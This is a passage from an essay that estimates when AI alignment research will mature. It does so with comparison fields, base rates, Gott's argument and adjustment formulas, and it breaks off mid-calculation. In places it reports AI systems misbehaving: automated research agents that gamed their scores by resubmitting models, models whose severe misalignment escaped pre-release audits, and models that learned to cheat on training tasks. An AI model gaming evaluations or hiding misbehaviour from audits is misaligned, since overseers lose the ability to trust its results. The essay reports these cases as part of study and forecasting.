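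### How well analogies predict

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, wanted to know whether experts predict better when they use analogies systematically. In the procedure from Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting*, each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, rates how closely each resembles the new case, and matches its outcome to one of the new case's possible outcomes. An administrator then works out the forecast from those answers, so the expert can't ignore the cases after listing them, the way Kahneman's curriculum team ignored Fox's.

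Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested this procedure on eight conflicts by asking experts to predict what the people involved would decide. Experts using their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Experts using the procedure were right 46 percent of the time, rising to 60 percent among those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with other people did not improve accuracy.

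These results support using analogies, but more than half of the structured forecasts were still wrong. The experts who reached 60 percent may also have already known more about conflicts, so the procedure may not fully explain their accuracy. Theising and colleagues add that the cases came from the experts' memories, and people remember striking cases more easily than typical ones. Someone who remembers the breaking of a famous cipher may think cryptography matured more slowly and with more trouble than it did.

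In a related study of experts' unaided forecasts, the 68 made with high confidence were right 28 percent of the time, and the 35 made with low confidence were right 41 percent of the time, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. A planner should not give a comparison field extra weight just because its advocate sounds sure of it.

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests on business forecasts. In one, private-equity investors described a deal they were considering and estimated its return. They then recalled two similar past deals, compared the quality of those deals with that of the new one, and wrote down what the past deals had earned. In Mauboussin's account, the investors expected almost 30 percent from the new deal, while the past deals had averaged close to 20 percent. Nobody expected the new deal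 to do worse than the past ones. Given the chance to revise, more than 80 percent of those who had forecast a higher return than their past deals earned lowered their estimate.

That shows past cases can change people's minds. Mauboussin does not say what the new deals earned, so we can't tell from his figures whether the lower forecasts were more accurate. The size of the gap also varies. In a similar exercise in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, a private-equity group expected a median return of about 50 percent, more than double that of the most similar investments.

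Their other test, on film revenue, compared forecasts with real outcomes. Lovallo says on the McKinsey podcast that the researchers matched each new film with 40 others that had a similar genre, actors and story. People rated how similar the films were from little more than a poster and a short description. Adding these ratings to the usual predictors, such as budget, gave an average error of 25 percent. In their paper, Lovallo and colleagues report that the method also beat standard statistical models. A studio head told Lovallo that his own forecasts were typically out by 100 percent and that he had never used more than two comparison films. He still turned down the method because he didn't want a record showing that he should have chosen differently.

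Films suit this method because studios release many of them and learn the revenue within months. The questions in the largest test of training in comparison classes, the Good Judgment Project, also suited it. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Some volunteers took a course of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to begin with a comparison class. For example, to estimate whether a ruler would lose power within a year, they would look up how often similar rulers do.

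Welton Chang and his colleagues on the project reported in 2016 that, over four years, trained volunteers scored 6 to 11 percent better than untrained ones. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. The course also covered updating, statistical models and learning from mistakes, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of each. Theising and colleagues cite later work by Karvetski and others, who found that using base rates improves accuracy. But most tournament questions closed within about a year, so these results provide little evidence about forecasts over the decades a research field takes to mature.

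The evidence therefore supports choosing several cases systematically and adjusting the estimate to reflect them, but it does not show that four fields can predict a fifth field's time to maturity to within ten years.

### Combining the spans

The simplest way to combine the four fields is to give them equal weight and take the median. The steps are:

1. Put the spans in order: 22, 25, 44 and over 56 years.
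2. Find the middle of the list. With four spans, it lies between the second and third, 25 and 44.
3. Take the midpoint, (25 + 44)/2 = 34.5, or about 35 years.
4. Add it to the start date. From 2016, this gives about 2051.

The median has a practical advantage here because computer security has no final span yet. Its span will be the longest whether it ends up at 60 years or 200, so the median stays the same. The mean depends on the final span, so a planner can calculate only a lower bound, (22 + 25 + 44 + 56)/4, or about 37 years.

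The median of 35 years is imprecise. None of the four fields finished between years 25 and 44, so any number in that gap would divide the list in half equally well. Removing any one field would move the median to either 25 or 44 years.

| Field left out | Spans that remain | Median span | Date from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22, 25, 44, over 56 | About 35 | 2051 |
| Computer security | 22, 25, 44 | 25 | 2041 |
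| Molecular biology | 22, 25, over 56 | 25 | 2041 |
| Bioethics | 25, 44, over 56 | 44 | 2060 |
| Cryptography | 22, 44, over 56 | 44 | 2060 |

There are reasonable arguments for excluding each field. Computer security may have been partly stuck on alignment's own problem, as Dai argued, and molecular biology spent years on chemistry that has no counterpart in software. Bioethics never had to make a method work, and cryptography had a ready-made theory to build on. Excluding only bioethics gives an estimate of 2060, while excluding only molecular biology gives 2041, so two defensible choices lead to estimates 19 years apart.

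Weights offer a less abrupt choice than keeping or dropping a field. Lovallo and colleagues favour giving more weight to the cases that most resemble the new one without throwing the others away. A forecast built like this is a weighted mixture. Each field gets a weight, the weights add up to one, and the chance that alignment has matured by a given year is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t) + w₄F₄(t)

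where F₁(t) is the chance of maturing within t years if alignment behaves like the first field, and so on. In the crudest version, each field is certain about its own span. If alignment behaves like cryptography, F jumps from zero to one at 25 years.

The next table applies three sets of weights. A planner who thinks alignment resembles cryptography won't expect it to take exactly 25 years, so the last column relaxes the crude version by spreading the weight on each finished field evenly from half to one and a half times that field's span, such as 12.5 to 37.5 years for cryptography. All the weight on computer security stays beyond year 56.

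| Weights | Matured by 2041 | Matured by 2060 | Median date, exact spans | Median date, spread spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 50% | 75% | About 2051 | 2048 |
| Bioethics 10%, the others 30% each | 40% | 70% | 2060 | 2053 |
| Cryptography 40%, the others 20% each | 60% | 80% | 2041 | 2046 |

With exact spans, the median depends only on whether bioethics and cryptography together carry more or less than half the weight. Equal weights put them at exactly half, so the smallest change moves the median to 2041 or 2060, while the chance of maturing by 2060 stays between 70 and 80 percent. Spreading each span over a range also makes the median more stable, and the three estimates then differ by seven years instead of 19. Where people disagree about weights, it is better to publish probabilities for particular dates than a median.

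The spread between the fields has to stay in the answer. Someone who averages the four spans and reports "35 years, give or take five" is predicting a period in which no comparison field finished. Keeping the spread also changes how uncertain the forecast looks. The variance of a mixture, which is its standard deviation squared, has two parts:

variance of the mixture = average variance within fields + variance between the fields' averages

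Suppose a planner uses only the three finished fields, weights them equally and gives each span a standard deviation of five years. The variance within fields is 5² = 25. The spans of 22, 25 and 44 years average about 30, and the variance between them is about 95. The total variance is about 120, so the standard deviation is about 11 years, more than double the five years a planner would get by ignoring the differences between fields. Including computer security would make it larger.

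Even the equal-weight mixture is too confident, because it gives alignment no chance of being unlike all four fields. If alignment is a fifth draw from the same pool, the four spans divide its possible time to maturity into five ranges, each equally likely. Two of these ranges lie below 25 years and three lie below 44, so alignment has a 40 percent chance of maturing by 2041 and a 60 percent chance by 2060, compared with 50 and 75 percent under the mixture. These figures better reflect the uncertainty of someone who has no strong views about the four fields. The forecast would then run from before 2038 to well after 2072, with the median somewhere in the 2040s or 2050s.

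### An estimate from age alone

A planner who distrusts every comparison field can still estimate how long alignment will take to mature from its present age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made this kind of argument famous in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no special knowledge of German politics, so he reasoned that his visit had come at a random point in the wall's life and had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. If it did, the wall would last for between a third of its current age and three times that age again, or about 2.7 to 24 more years. It came down in 1989, 20 years after his visit.

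The reasoning for a research field starts with a scale-free prior, which is a starting belief with no preferred length of time. On this prior, a field is as likely to take between 10 and 20 years as between 100 and 200. In symbols, the probability of a total span T is proportional to 1/T. The second ingredient is Gott's assumption that we are looking at a random moment in the field's life. A field of 100 years has only one year in a hundred in which it is ten years old, so the chance of catching it at a particular age is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives 1/T². If A is the field's present age, adding up the probability of every span longer than t gives

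P(T > t) = A/t

The chance is one half when t = 2A, so a field has an even chance of finishing within another period equal to its present age. It has a one in four chance of finishing within another third of its age, and a three in four chance within another three times its age.

| Start of alignment | Age in 2026 | One in four chance by | Even chance by | Three in four chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
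| 2016 | 10 | 2029 | 2036 | 2056 |
| 2014 | 12 | 2030 | 2038 | 2062 |
| 2000 | 26 | 2035 | 2052 | 2104 |

The rule fits Snodin and Kinniment's technology fields reasonably well. Nine of the ten were not yet self-sustaining at age ten, and four of those nine were by age 20, close to the half that the rule predicts. It does badly on the four comparison fields. None had finished by age 20, which would happen only one time in 16 if each had an even chance of finishing between ages ten and 20. Four cases prove little, and people may pick these fields for comparison because they were long and difficult. Still, the result is a reason to treat 2036 as early.

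The rule also assumes that the field will finish eventually. Kahneman's question to Fox showed how much it matters if some cases never do. If a planner gives alignment a one in five chance of never reaching dependable results, solving 0.2 + 0.8 × 10/t = 0.5 for the 2016 start gives about 27 years. That moves the date by which alignment has an even chance of maturing from 2036 to about 2043. The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is also doubtful, because people ask how long alignment will take when AI systems are advancing quickly or causing trouble, and those may be unusual years in the field's history.

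Most importantly, the age-based rule replaces a dispute about comparison fields with one about the start date. Each year that a planner moves the start earlier adds a year to the estimated time remaining, so counting from Wiener's warning in 1960 gives an even chance of maturity only by 2092. With comparison fields, an earlier start gives an earlier date if the fields' spans stay the same. Moving alignment's start from 2016 to 2000 then changes the equal-weight date from 2051 to 2035, while the age-based date changes from 2036 to 2052.

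An optimist can therefore count from 2000 when using comparison fields and from 2016 when using age, and a pessimist can do the reverse. Neither formula can be used to decide whether a handful of people at a private institute in 2000 amounted to a field, but the answer changes either estimate by 16 years.

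## Adjusting the estimate for ways alignment differs

The four comparison fields give a median of about 35 years, but alignment is not a copy of any of them. Researchers who know its open problems may have good reasons to expect a shorter or longer wait, and a planner has to decide how much those reasons should count. In the 1970s Kahneman worked on this question for the US military's research agency with another psychologist, Amos Tversky. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, which they published more widely in 1979, divide a forecast into five steps:

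1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find the average outcome in the class and how much outcomes vary.
3. Ask an expert for an estimate from the details of the case.
4. Judge how well estimates of this kind predict outcomes.
5. Move the expert's estimate towards the class average. The less predictable the outcome, the further it should move.

For alignment, the comparison fields cover steps 1 and 2. The other steps correct the common mistake of making a prediction as extreme as the impression behind it. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor reads a novel and says it impressed him more than 95 percent of recent books of its type. He would probably predict sales in the top 5 percent. But book sales are hard to predict from a manuscript, so his best guess should lie between that figure and the average.

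### The formula

The predictability weight, r, is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the expert's estimate should move the forecast away from the class:

estimate = class average + r × (inside estimate − class average)

Suppose the editor expects to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and r is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. He should keep his 12,000 if r is 1, since his impressions are then always right, and predict 4,000 for every manuscript if r is 0, since they are then unrelated to sales.

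For durations, it is better to apply the formula to logarithms, which measure differences as ratios. A field that takes 70 years instead of 35 and one that takes 17.5 are both wrong by a factor of two, although one misses by 35 years and the other by 17.5. Suppose that in 2016 a researcher had gone through the open problems and expected dependable results in 10 years. With a class figure of 35 years and r = 0.3, the steps are:

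1. Take natural logarithms: ln 35 = 3.56 and ln 10 = 2.30.
2. Multiply the difference by r: 0.3 × (2.30 − 3.56) = −0.38.
3. Add this to the class figure: 3.56 − 0.38 = 3.18.
4. Convert back to years: e^3.18 is about 24.

The same calculation can be written as 35 × (10/35)^0.3 ≈ 24 years. If the count starts in 2016, alignment would give dependable results in about 2040. Applying the formula to the years instead of their logarithms gives 27.5 years.

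Both figures must count from the same starting year. If the researcher says in 2026 that alignment needs ten more years, the inside estimate is 20 years, because ten have already passed. The formula then gives about 30 years from that starting year, or 2046.

Kahneman and Tversky also say that the corrected forecast's range should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the class. With r = 0.3, this factor is 0.95, so the inside estimate moves the forecast by 11 years but narrows its range by only 5 percent. The four fields' spans run from 22 to over 56 years, and there is about a 60 percent chance that alignment's span falls in that range. After the correction, the range is about 15 to 38 years. The upper end could be much higher, because computer security has not yet matured.

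The procedure has weak support for a question like this one. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that nobody had evaluated it systematically and offered it as a suggestion for better practice. They also classed some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, as essentially unique problems with little or no relevant history. Forecasting when alignment will mature is more like that than like forecasting book sales. But they also warned that people who know a case in detail, or are deeply involved in it, tend to see it as more unusual than it is. Four comparison fields are a poor reference class, but they still provide some protection against a wildly unrealistic guess.

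### Setting r without a track record

When good records exist, r is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, which a weather service can calculate from its files. No such records exist for forecasts of when research fields would mature. For such cases, Kahneman and Tversky suggest ranking how predictable the quantity is against others whose predictability is known. A publisher might decide that book sales are easier to predict than the winning margin in a football game, but harder than the temperature two days ahead.

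Their other method is to ask the expert about pairs. For alignment, the expert could be asked how often someone who had studied two young research fields in detail could correctly say which would produce dependable results first. If p is the share of pairs the expert would get right, then r is roughly 2p − 1. An expert who would be right 65 percent of the time has an r of about 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, and one who would do no better than chance has an r of 0.

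| Pairs the expert gets right | r | Estimate in years | Date from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 35 | 2051 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 31 | 2047 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 24 | 2040 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 19 | 2035 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 2026 |

The last row has already failed, since alignment did not produce dependable results within ten years of 2016.

People who answer the question about pairs are likely to overrate their accuracy, because they know how cryptography and computer security turned out, and hindsight makes an outcome look easier to predict than it was. The shortcut, however, understates the correlation. If predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve, an expert who is right on 65 percent of pairs has a correlation of about 0.45, which would give 20 years instead of 24.

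Other evidence favours a low r for alignment at present. Kahneman's curriculum team badly underestimated its own task, and De Reyck found that forecasts based on a railway project's details became accurate only in its later stages. Alignment is still at an early stage. An r of 0.2 to 0.5 is reasonable and gives an estimate of 19 to 27 years. It should rise if researchers agree on what remains to be done.

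### Five disanalogies

The table lists the main disanalogies, meaning ways alignment differs from the comparison fields that could change how long it takes to mature. The sizes are judgments about how far each one alone could move a 35-year estimate from those fields, and someone else could defend different sizes.

| Disanalogy | Direction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Shorter | Up to 4 years |
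| Speed of experiments | Shorter | Up to 7 years |
| Help from AI | Shorter | Up to 17 years |
| Commercial pressure | Either way | Up to 5 years |
| Cost of failure | Longer | Up to 10 years, or alignment never matures |

Growth in the number of alignment researchers should shorten the estimate only if it exceeds growth in the comparison fields. Alignment grew from a few dozen full-time researchers in 2015 to several hundred in 2025, but the comparison fields also grew quickly once they were established, and the time they took to mature already reflects that growth.

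Commercial pressure brings money, staff and computers to alignment, because companies want products that do what customers ask. It also pushes companies to release systems before anyone understands how they work. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He says their systems would have to be millions of times safer to match the risk that people accept from nuclear reactors.

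### Calendar years and researcher-years

A researcher-year is the work one person does in a year. Adding researchers, whether people or AI agents, adds researcher-years, so ten people can supply ten in one calendar year. The time each comparison field took to mature is measured in calendar years, and more researchers shorten that time only if they can do the work in parallel.

Work on deciphering the genetic code could be done in parallel only after a method had been found. Once Nirenberg and Leder could test the code's three-letter words one at a time, 64 laboratories could in principle have tested one word each. But nobody could have started before Nirenberg and Matthaei had shown that artificial RNA would make a protein in a test tube.

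Suppose that 40 percent of a 35-year span must happen in sequence and that people can share out the rest. If extra researchers make the shared part five times faster, the calculation is:

1. Sequential work: 0.4 × 35 = 14 years.
2. Parallel work: 0.6 × 35 = 21 years, which falls to 21/5 = 4.2 years.
3. Total: 14 + 4.2, or about 18 years.

A tenfold speed-up of the parallel work gives 16 years, and no speed-up of that work gives less than 14. In general, a span of C years becomes C × (s + (1 − s)/k), where s is the sequential share and k is how many times faster the parallel work goes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

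The result depends heavily on the sequential share s, which nobody has measured for any of the four fields. With a fivefold speed-up, a share of 20 percent gives about 13 years and a share of 60 percent gives about 24. A speed-up that begins in 2026 can't shorten the ten years that have passed since 2016. If 40 percent of the remaining 25 years is sequential, they shrink to 10 + 15/5 = 13 years, and alignment matures in 2039 rather than 2034.

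Parallel work also has limits. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a second team of researchers adds almost nothing if it repeats the first team's work. He argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or ways to divide and combine their work. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try a change and see the result before choosing the next one.

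AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and notes without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes measuring the effect by giving progressively larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this for alignment research, any estimate of a fivefold speed-up is a guess.

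### Help from AI

The best evidence that AI can speed up alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small language models, such as deception and flattering the user. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and sharing results on a forum. The researchers scored each method by how much it narrowed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, so raising a model from 60 to 80 out of 100 would close half the gap.

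The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the people were paid $150. Agents that began from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

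The comparison is biased towards the agents because each person had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly due to luck. The agents also tended to converge, as one would expect from Trammell's argument. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap on flattery instead of 23 percent, though each version was run only once.

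The evidence against a large speed-up concerns work that nobody can score. Chen and colleagues chose faults for which other researchers had already built tests, and they warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create tests for AI systems and found that people still played a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas. Together, the studies suggest that agents can improve a score without human guidance but still need people to decide what to measure.

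Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the British government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that agents could produce a convincing but wrong case that a new system is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Developers train agents to win human approval, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. And if ten papers each find that a system is safe but all rest on the same mistaken assumption, they provide little more evidence than one. AI help could therefore lead experts to trust their methods sooner without making those methods trustworthy any sooner.

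Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, and none of the methods the team reported came from these attempts. The rate is low, but the team notes that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

A fivefold speed-up of parallel work is therefore plausible for faults that researchers can already measure. There is little evidence of any speed-up for the rest of alignment, so 18 years is optimistic.

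### Speed of experiments

Chen's agents trained a model in about 30 minutes on one chip, so they could try hundreds of ideas in two days. Molecular biologists needed days to grow and test their bacteria, and bioethicists could not run experiments on their principles. Faster experiments, unlike extra researchers, also shorten work in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

The advantage of faster experiments is likely to shrink. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious faults will appear only after a system has worked on a task for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them. Trammell points out that more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once but does not make any one of them finish sooner. A saving of up to 7 years assumes that faster experiments cut the whole span by a fifth, and it could be smaller if the important experiments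 turn out to be slow.

### Whether more years would be enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at his institute, raise an objection that none of these adjustments can address. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, their book's website, they say they think a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough to align artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that even three hundred years would probably end in the wrong answer if nobody could test the theories on systems that had become radically smarter.

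Yudkowsky and Soares use astronomy as an example. By about 500 CE scholars had agreed that the Sun went round the Earth, and they kept that view until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. Scientists often agree on a wrong theory, and they usually recover because evidence eventually contradicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for superintelligence, the contradicting evidence would be a disaster that nobody survived.

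The comparison fields support part of this argument. Cryptographers reached AES only after people had broken DES, so their 25 years include a retry. The objection also shows a weakness in using dependable results as a milestone, because experts can trust a method that is wrong, as those who chose MD5 did.

A field can sometimes find its mistakes without a disaster. McLean showed what was missing from Bell and LaPadula's security theorem by describing a hypothetical system, before any spy had exploited the gap. But his example came 14 years after the theorem, and by then the Defense Department had built its rating criteria around their model.

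Others reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that developers can fail on weaker systems and learn from it, as engineers improved steam engines long before anyone had a theory of heat. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, wrote in a passage quoted by Transformer that alignment is easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and still recover. He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because models are expensive to build, improve slowly during training and have progressed smoothly so far. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic adds that researchers can practise on models they deliberately train to misbehave.

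The reply makes two testable claims, that developers learn from failures and that the lessons still work on more capable systems. Events in 2026 give mixed support to the first. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment. The company survived the failure and added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

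There is also some evidence that lessons carry over to more capable systems. The methods in Chen's study still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment test, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

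These gaps in ability are small, and people could still judge the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that iteration will be enough once models are superhuman, since an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone noticed the error. The disagreement is mostly about systems that people can no longer check, and nobody has evidence about those.

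Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment might never succeed by the usual route, so the objection is better included in a forecast as a chance of never finishing than as extra years. The 40 percent of curriculum teams that never finished can be treated the same way. Suppose a planner gives a 70 percent chance that lessons from weaker systems will carry over, and assumes that alignment otherwise never matures. An even chance overall then requires a 50/70 = 71 percent chance in the favourable case. If spans follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the range of 15 to 38 years given earlier, reaching that chance takes about 32 years, which moves the date from 2040 to 2048. If the planner puts the chance that lessons carry over below 50 percent, there is no such date, because the overall chance never reaches 50 percent.

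### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count a difference twice. Suppose the researcher expected alignment to take 10 years because AI would do much of the work. If the planner also cuts the class figure from 35 to 18 years for that reason, the formula gives 18 × (10/18)^0.3, or about 15 years, and the estimated date moves from 2040 to 2031 without any new evidence. Each difference should go into either the inside estimate or the class figure. Adding up the savings in the table of disanalogies also counts the same effects more than once. Subtracting all four from 35 leaves an absurd two years, because more researchers, faster experiments and AI help mostly shorten the same work.

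People also adjust only in the direction they like. Someone who uses only the differences that lengthen the span can reach 50 years from the same table by adding 5 years for commercial pressure and 10 for the consequences of failure. One safeguard is to ask how each difference could also move the estimate in the opposite direction. For example, AI agents may speed up alignment research, but they also help companies build more capable systems, which are harder to align.

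Finally, a planner who chooses the adjustments after seeing the result can pick them to fit a preferred date. A funder who hopes for 2035 can get it by setting r at 0.5, a colleague who prefers 2047 can choose 0.1, and both values can sound reasonable to people who want them. The planner should write down the class figure, the disanalogies and their directions before calculating anything. It also helps if the person who sets r has not seen the inside estimate, since r should depend on how well such estimates predict in general.

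## Treating alignment as one field or as several

The 24-year estimate assumes that alignment matures as a whole. A planner could instead divide the research into subfields, use a closer comparison field to estimate how long each will take to mature, and combine the estimates into a single date. These comparisons should be fairer, because people who study the inside of a neural network work more like biologists than like cryptographers. But the combined date can shift by decades, depending on whether alignment needs every subfield to succeed or only one.

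### What the parts might be

In November 2025 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic listed nine research directions in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Four of them could plausibly have spans of their own:

- interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings;
- scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check directly;
- model organisms, the deliberately misbehaving models on which researchers test remedies;
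- generalization science, the attempt to predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training.

The other five directions draw on these four. "One-shotting" alignment means designing a training process that works the first time, even if nobody can check the result. Introspective honesty means training models to report their real intentions, and robust character training means making good behaviour stable enough to survive later training. Control means preventing a misaligned model from doing damage. The last direction is using AI systems to do the research on the other eight.

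These directions depend on each other. Hubinger expects the best evidence for a one-shot training process to come from trying it on model organisms first, and he wants to use interpretability to catch misalignment during training. Another researcher would divide the field differently. For example, Hubinger's list has no separate entry for theoretical work, which anyone comparing alignment with mathematics would naturally add as a fifth.

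### A closer comparison for each part

Interpretability could be compared to any of at least three fields: biology, neuroscience and physics. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses biology, but it also likens its maps of a model's workings to the wiring diagrams that neuroscientists draw of the brain. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some of the methods are similar to those of neuroscience too. To find out whether a network represents a fact, such as the grammatical role of a word, researchers train a simple program to read the fact from the network's internal activity. Neuroscientists were already doing essentially the same with brain scans.

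*Interpretability through two lenses* makes the case for physics. A gas contains a huge number of molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure describe it well, and the essay's author hopes to find equally simple laws for neural networks. One reader objected that such averages would miss the failures that matter, because a quantity averaged over millions of a model's internal numbers won't reveal whether a single rhyming sentence can get the model to ignore its safeguards.

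The estimate depends on which of these fields is used. Molecular biology took 28 years to reach agreed definitions. Thermodynamics took 41, from Sadi Carnot's 1824 book on heat engines to Rudolf Clausius's definition of entropy in 1865. Neuroscience is the most discouraging of the three, because nobody can yet explain how brain cells produce a sentence, although Santiago Ramón y Cajal showed in the late 1880s that the brain consists of separate cells.

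Interpretability researchers also have no shared formal definition of the mechanisms they are looking for, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes their work as still largely qualitative. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods by whether their claims can be proved wrong, reproduced and used to make predictions, and finds that none meets all three standards.

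Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, found six research programmes with different aims and no accepted way to compare their results. They also describe how researchers have disagreed about how to explain even a small network that has learned a simple mathematical operation. One team explained the network's method in 2023, another called that explanation incomplete in 2024 and offered its own, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Studying larger models also takes a lot of computing. Building one kind of interpretability tool for a model with nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, can take thousands of hours on specialised chips.

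For scalable oversight, the closest field is complexity theory, the study of which problems computers can solve or check efficiently. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) builds on the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of the field that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff founded in 1985. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. If a false claim has a one in two chance of surviving each round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of surviving ten is about one in a thousand. When the checker is a person, the guarantee also depends on how often that person makes mistakes in checking, and somebody has to estimate that error rate for each use.

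CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement demande de propositions* (2025), a Canadian call for research proposals, lists complexity theory and cryptography among the disciplines relevant to alignment, along with game theory, learning theory and cognitive science.

Scalable oversight has a more precise theory than interpretability but less practical use. Its best-known method is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In experiments, judges were more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also did best in an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight game, reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls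 the evidence for debate mainly theoretical, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

Hubinger argued in 2025 that the methods were not yet needed, because people could still understand what models were doing by reading the record of it. If he is right, slow adoption is little evidence of how well the methods would work.

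Research on model organisms has already produced a useful remedy. Models that learn to cheat on training tasks can go on to misbehave in other ways. Researchers found that they could often prevent the other misbehavior by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, a technique they call inoculation prompting. Hubinger wants researchers to use model organisms next to study training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because such tasks reward a system for gathering money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that this kind of training would be a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 percent, and in late 2025 he still considered it the most worrying possibility.

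Hubinger names no comparison field for generalization science. The nearest is probably statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule learned from examples will work on new ones. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published conditions under which it will. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard neural networks could memorise random labels for images, so those conditions could not explain why the same networks did well with real labels. After 55 years, learning theorists still can't reliably predict how a large network will behave outside its training.

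People compare theoretical work on alignment with mathematics, often with the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Stephen Cook posed it in 1971, and it is still open. Chris Olah of Anthropic placed it near the hard end of a scale of how hard alignment might be, with the steam engine and the Apollo programme in the middle. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, the comparison fits if current research won't help with superintelligence and the solution depends on an abstract advance that hardly anyone is working on. The essay's author doubts both conditions. Mathematics is also little help in estimating dates, because a proof can come soon after the question or, like that of the four-colour theorem, 124 years later.

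### Joining the spans

Suppose each subfield now has its own forecast. Let F₁(t) be the chance that the first subfield gives dependable results within t years, F₂(t) the chance for the second, and so on. If the subfields are independent and alignment needs all of them, the chances multiply:

F(t) = F₁(t) × F₂(t) × … × Fₙ(t)

If any one of them is enough, alignment is unfinished only while every subfield is unfinished, so the formula is one minus the product of the failures:

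F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × (1 − F₂(t)) × … × (1 − Fₙ(t))

This example divides alignment into five subfields, the four from Hubinger's list and theoretical work. For simplicity, all of them start in 2016 and have a median time to maturity of 24 years. The natural logarithm of that time is assumed to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7. Since e^0.7 is about 2, each subfield has about a two in three chance of taking between 12 and 48 years.

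At 24 years, each subfield has an even chance of being finished. The chance that all five are finished is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, and the chance that at least one is finished is about 97 percent. To find the median when all five are needed:

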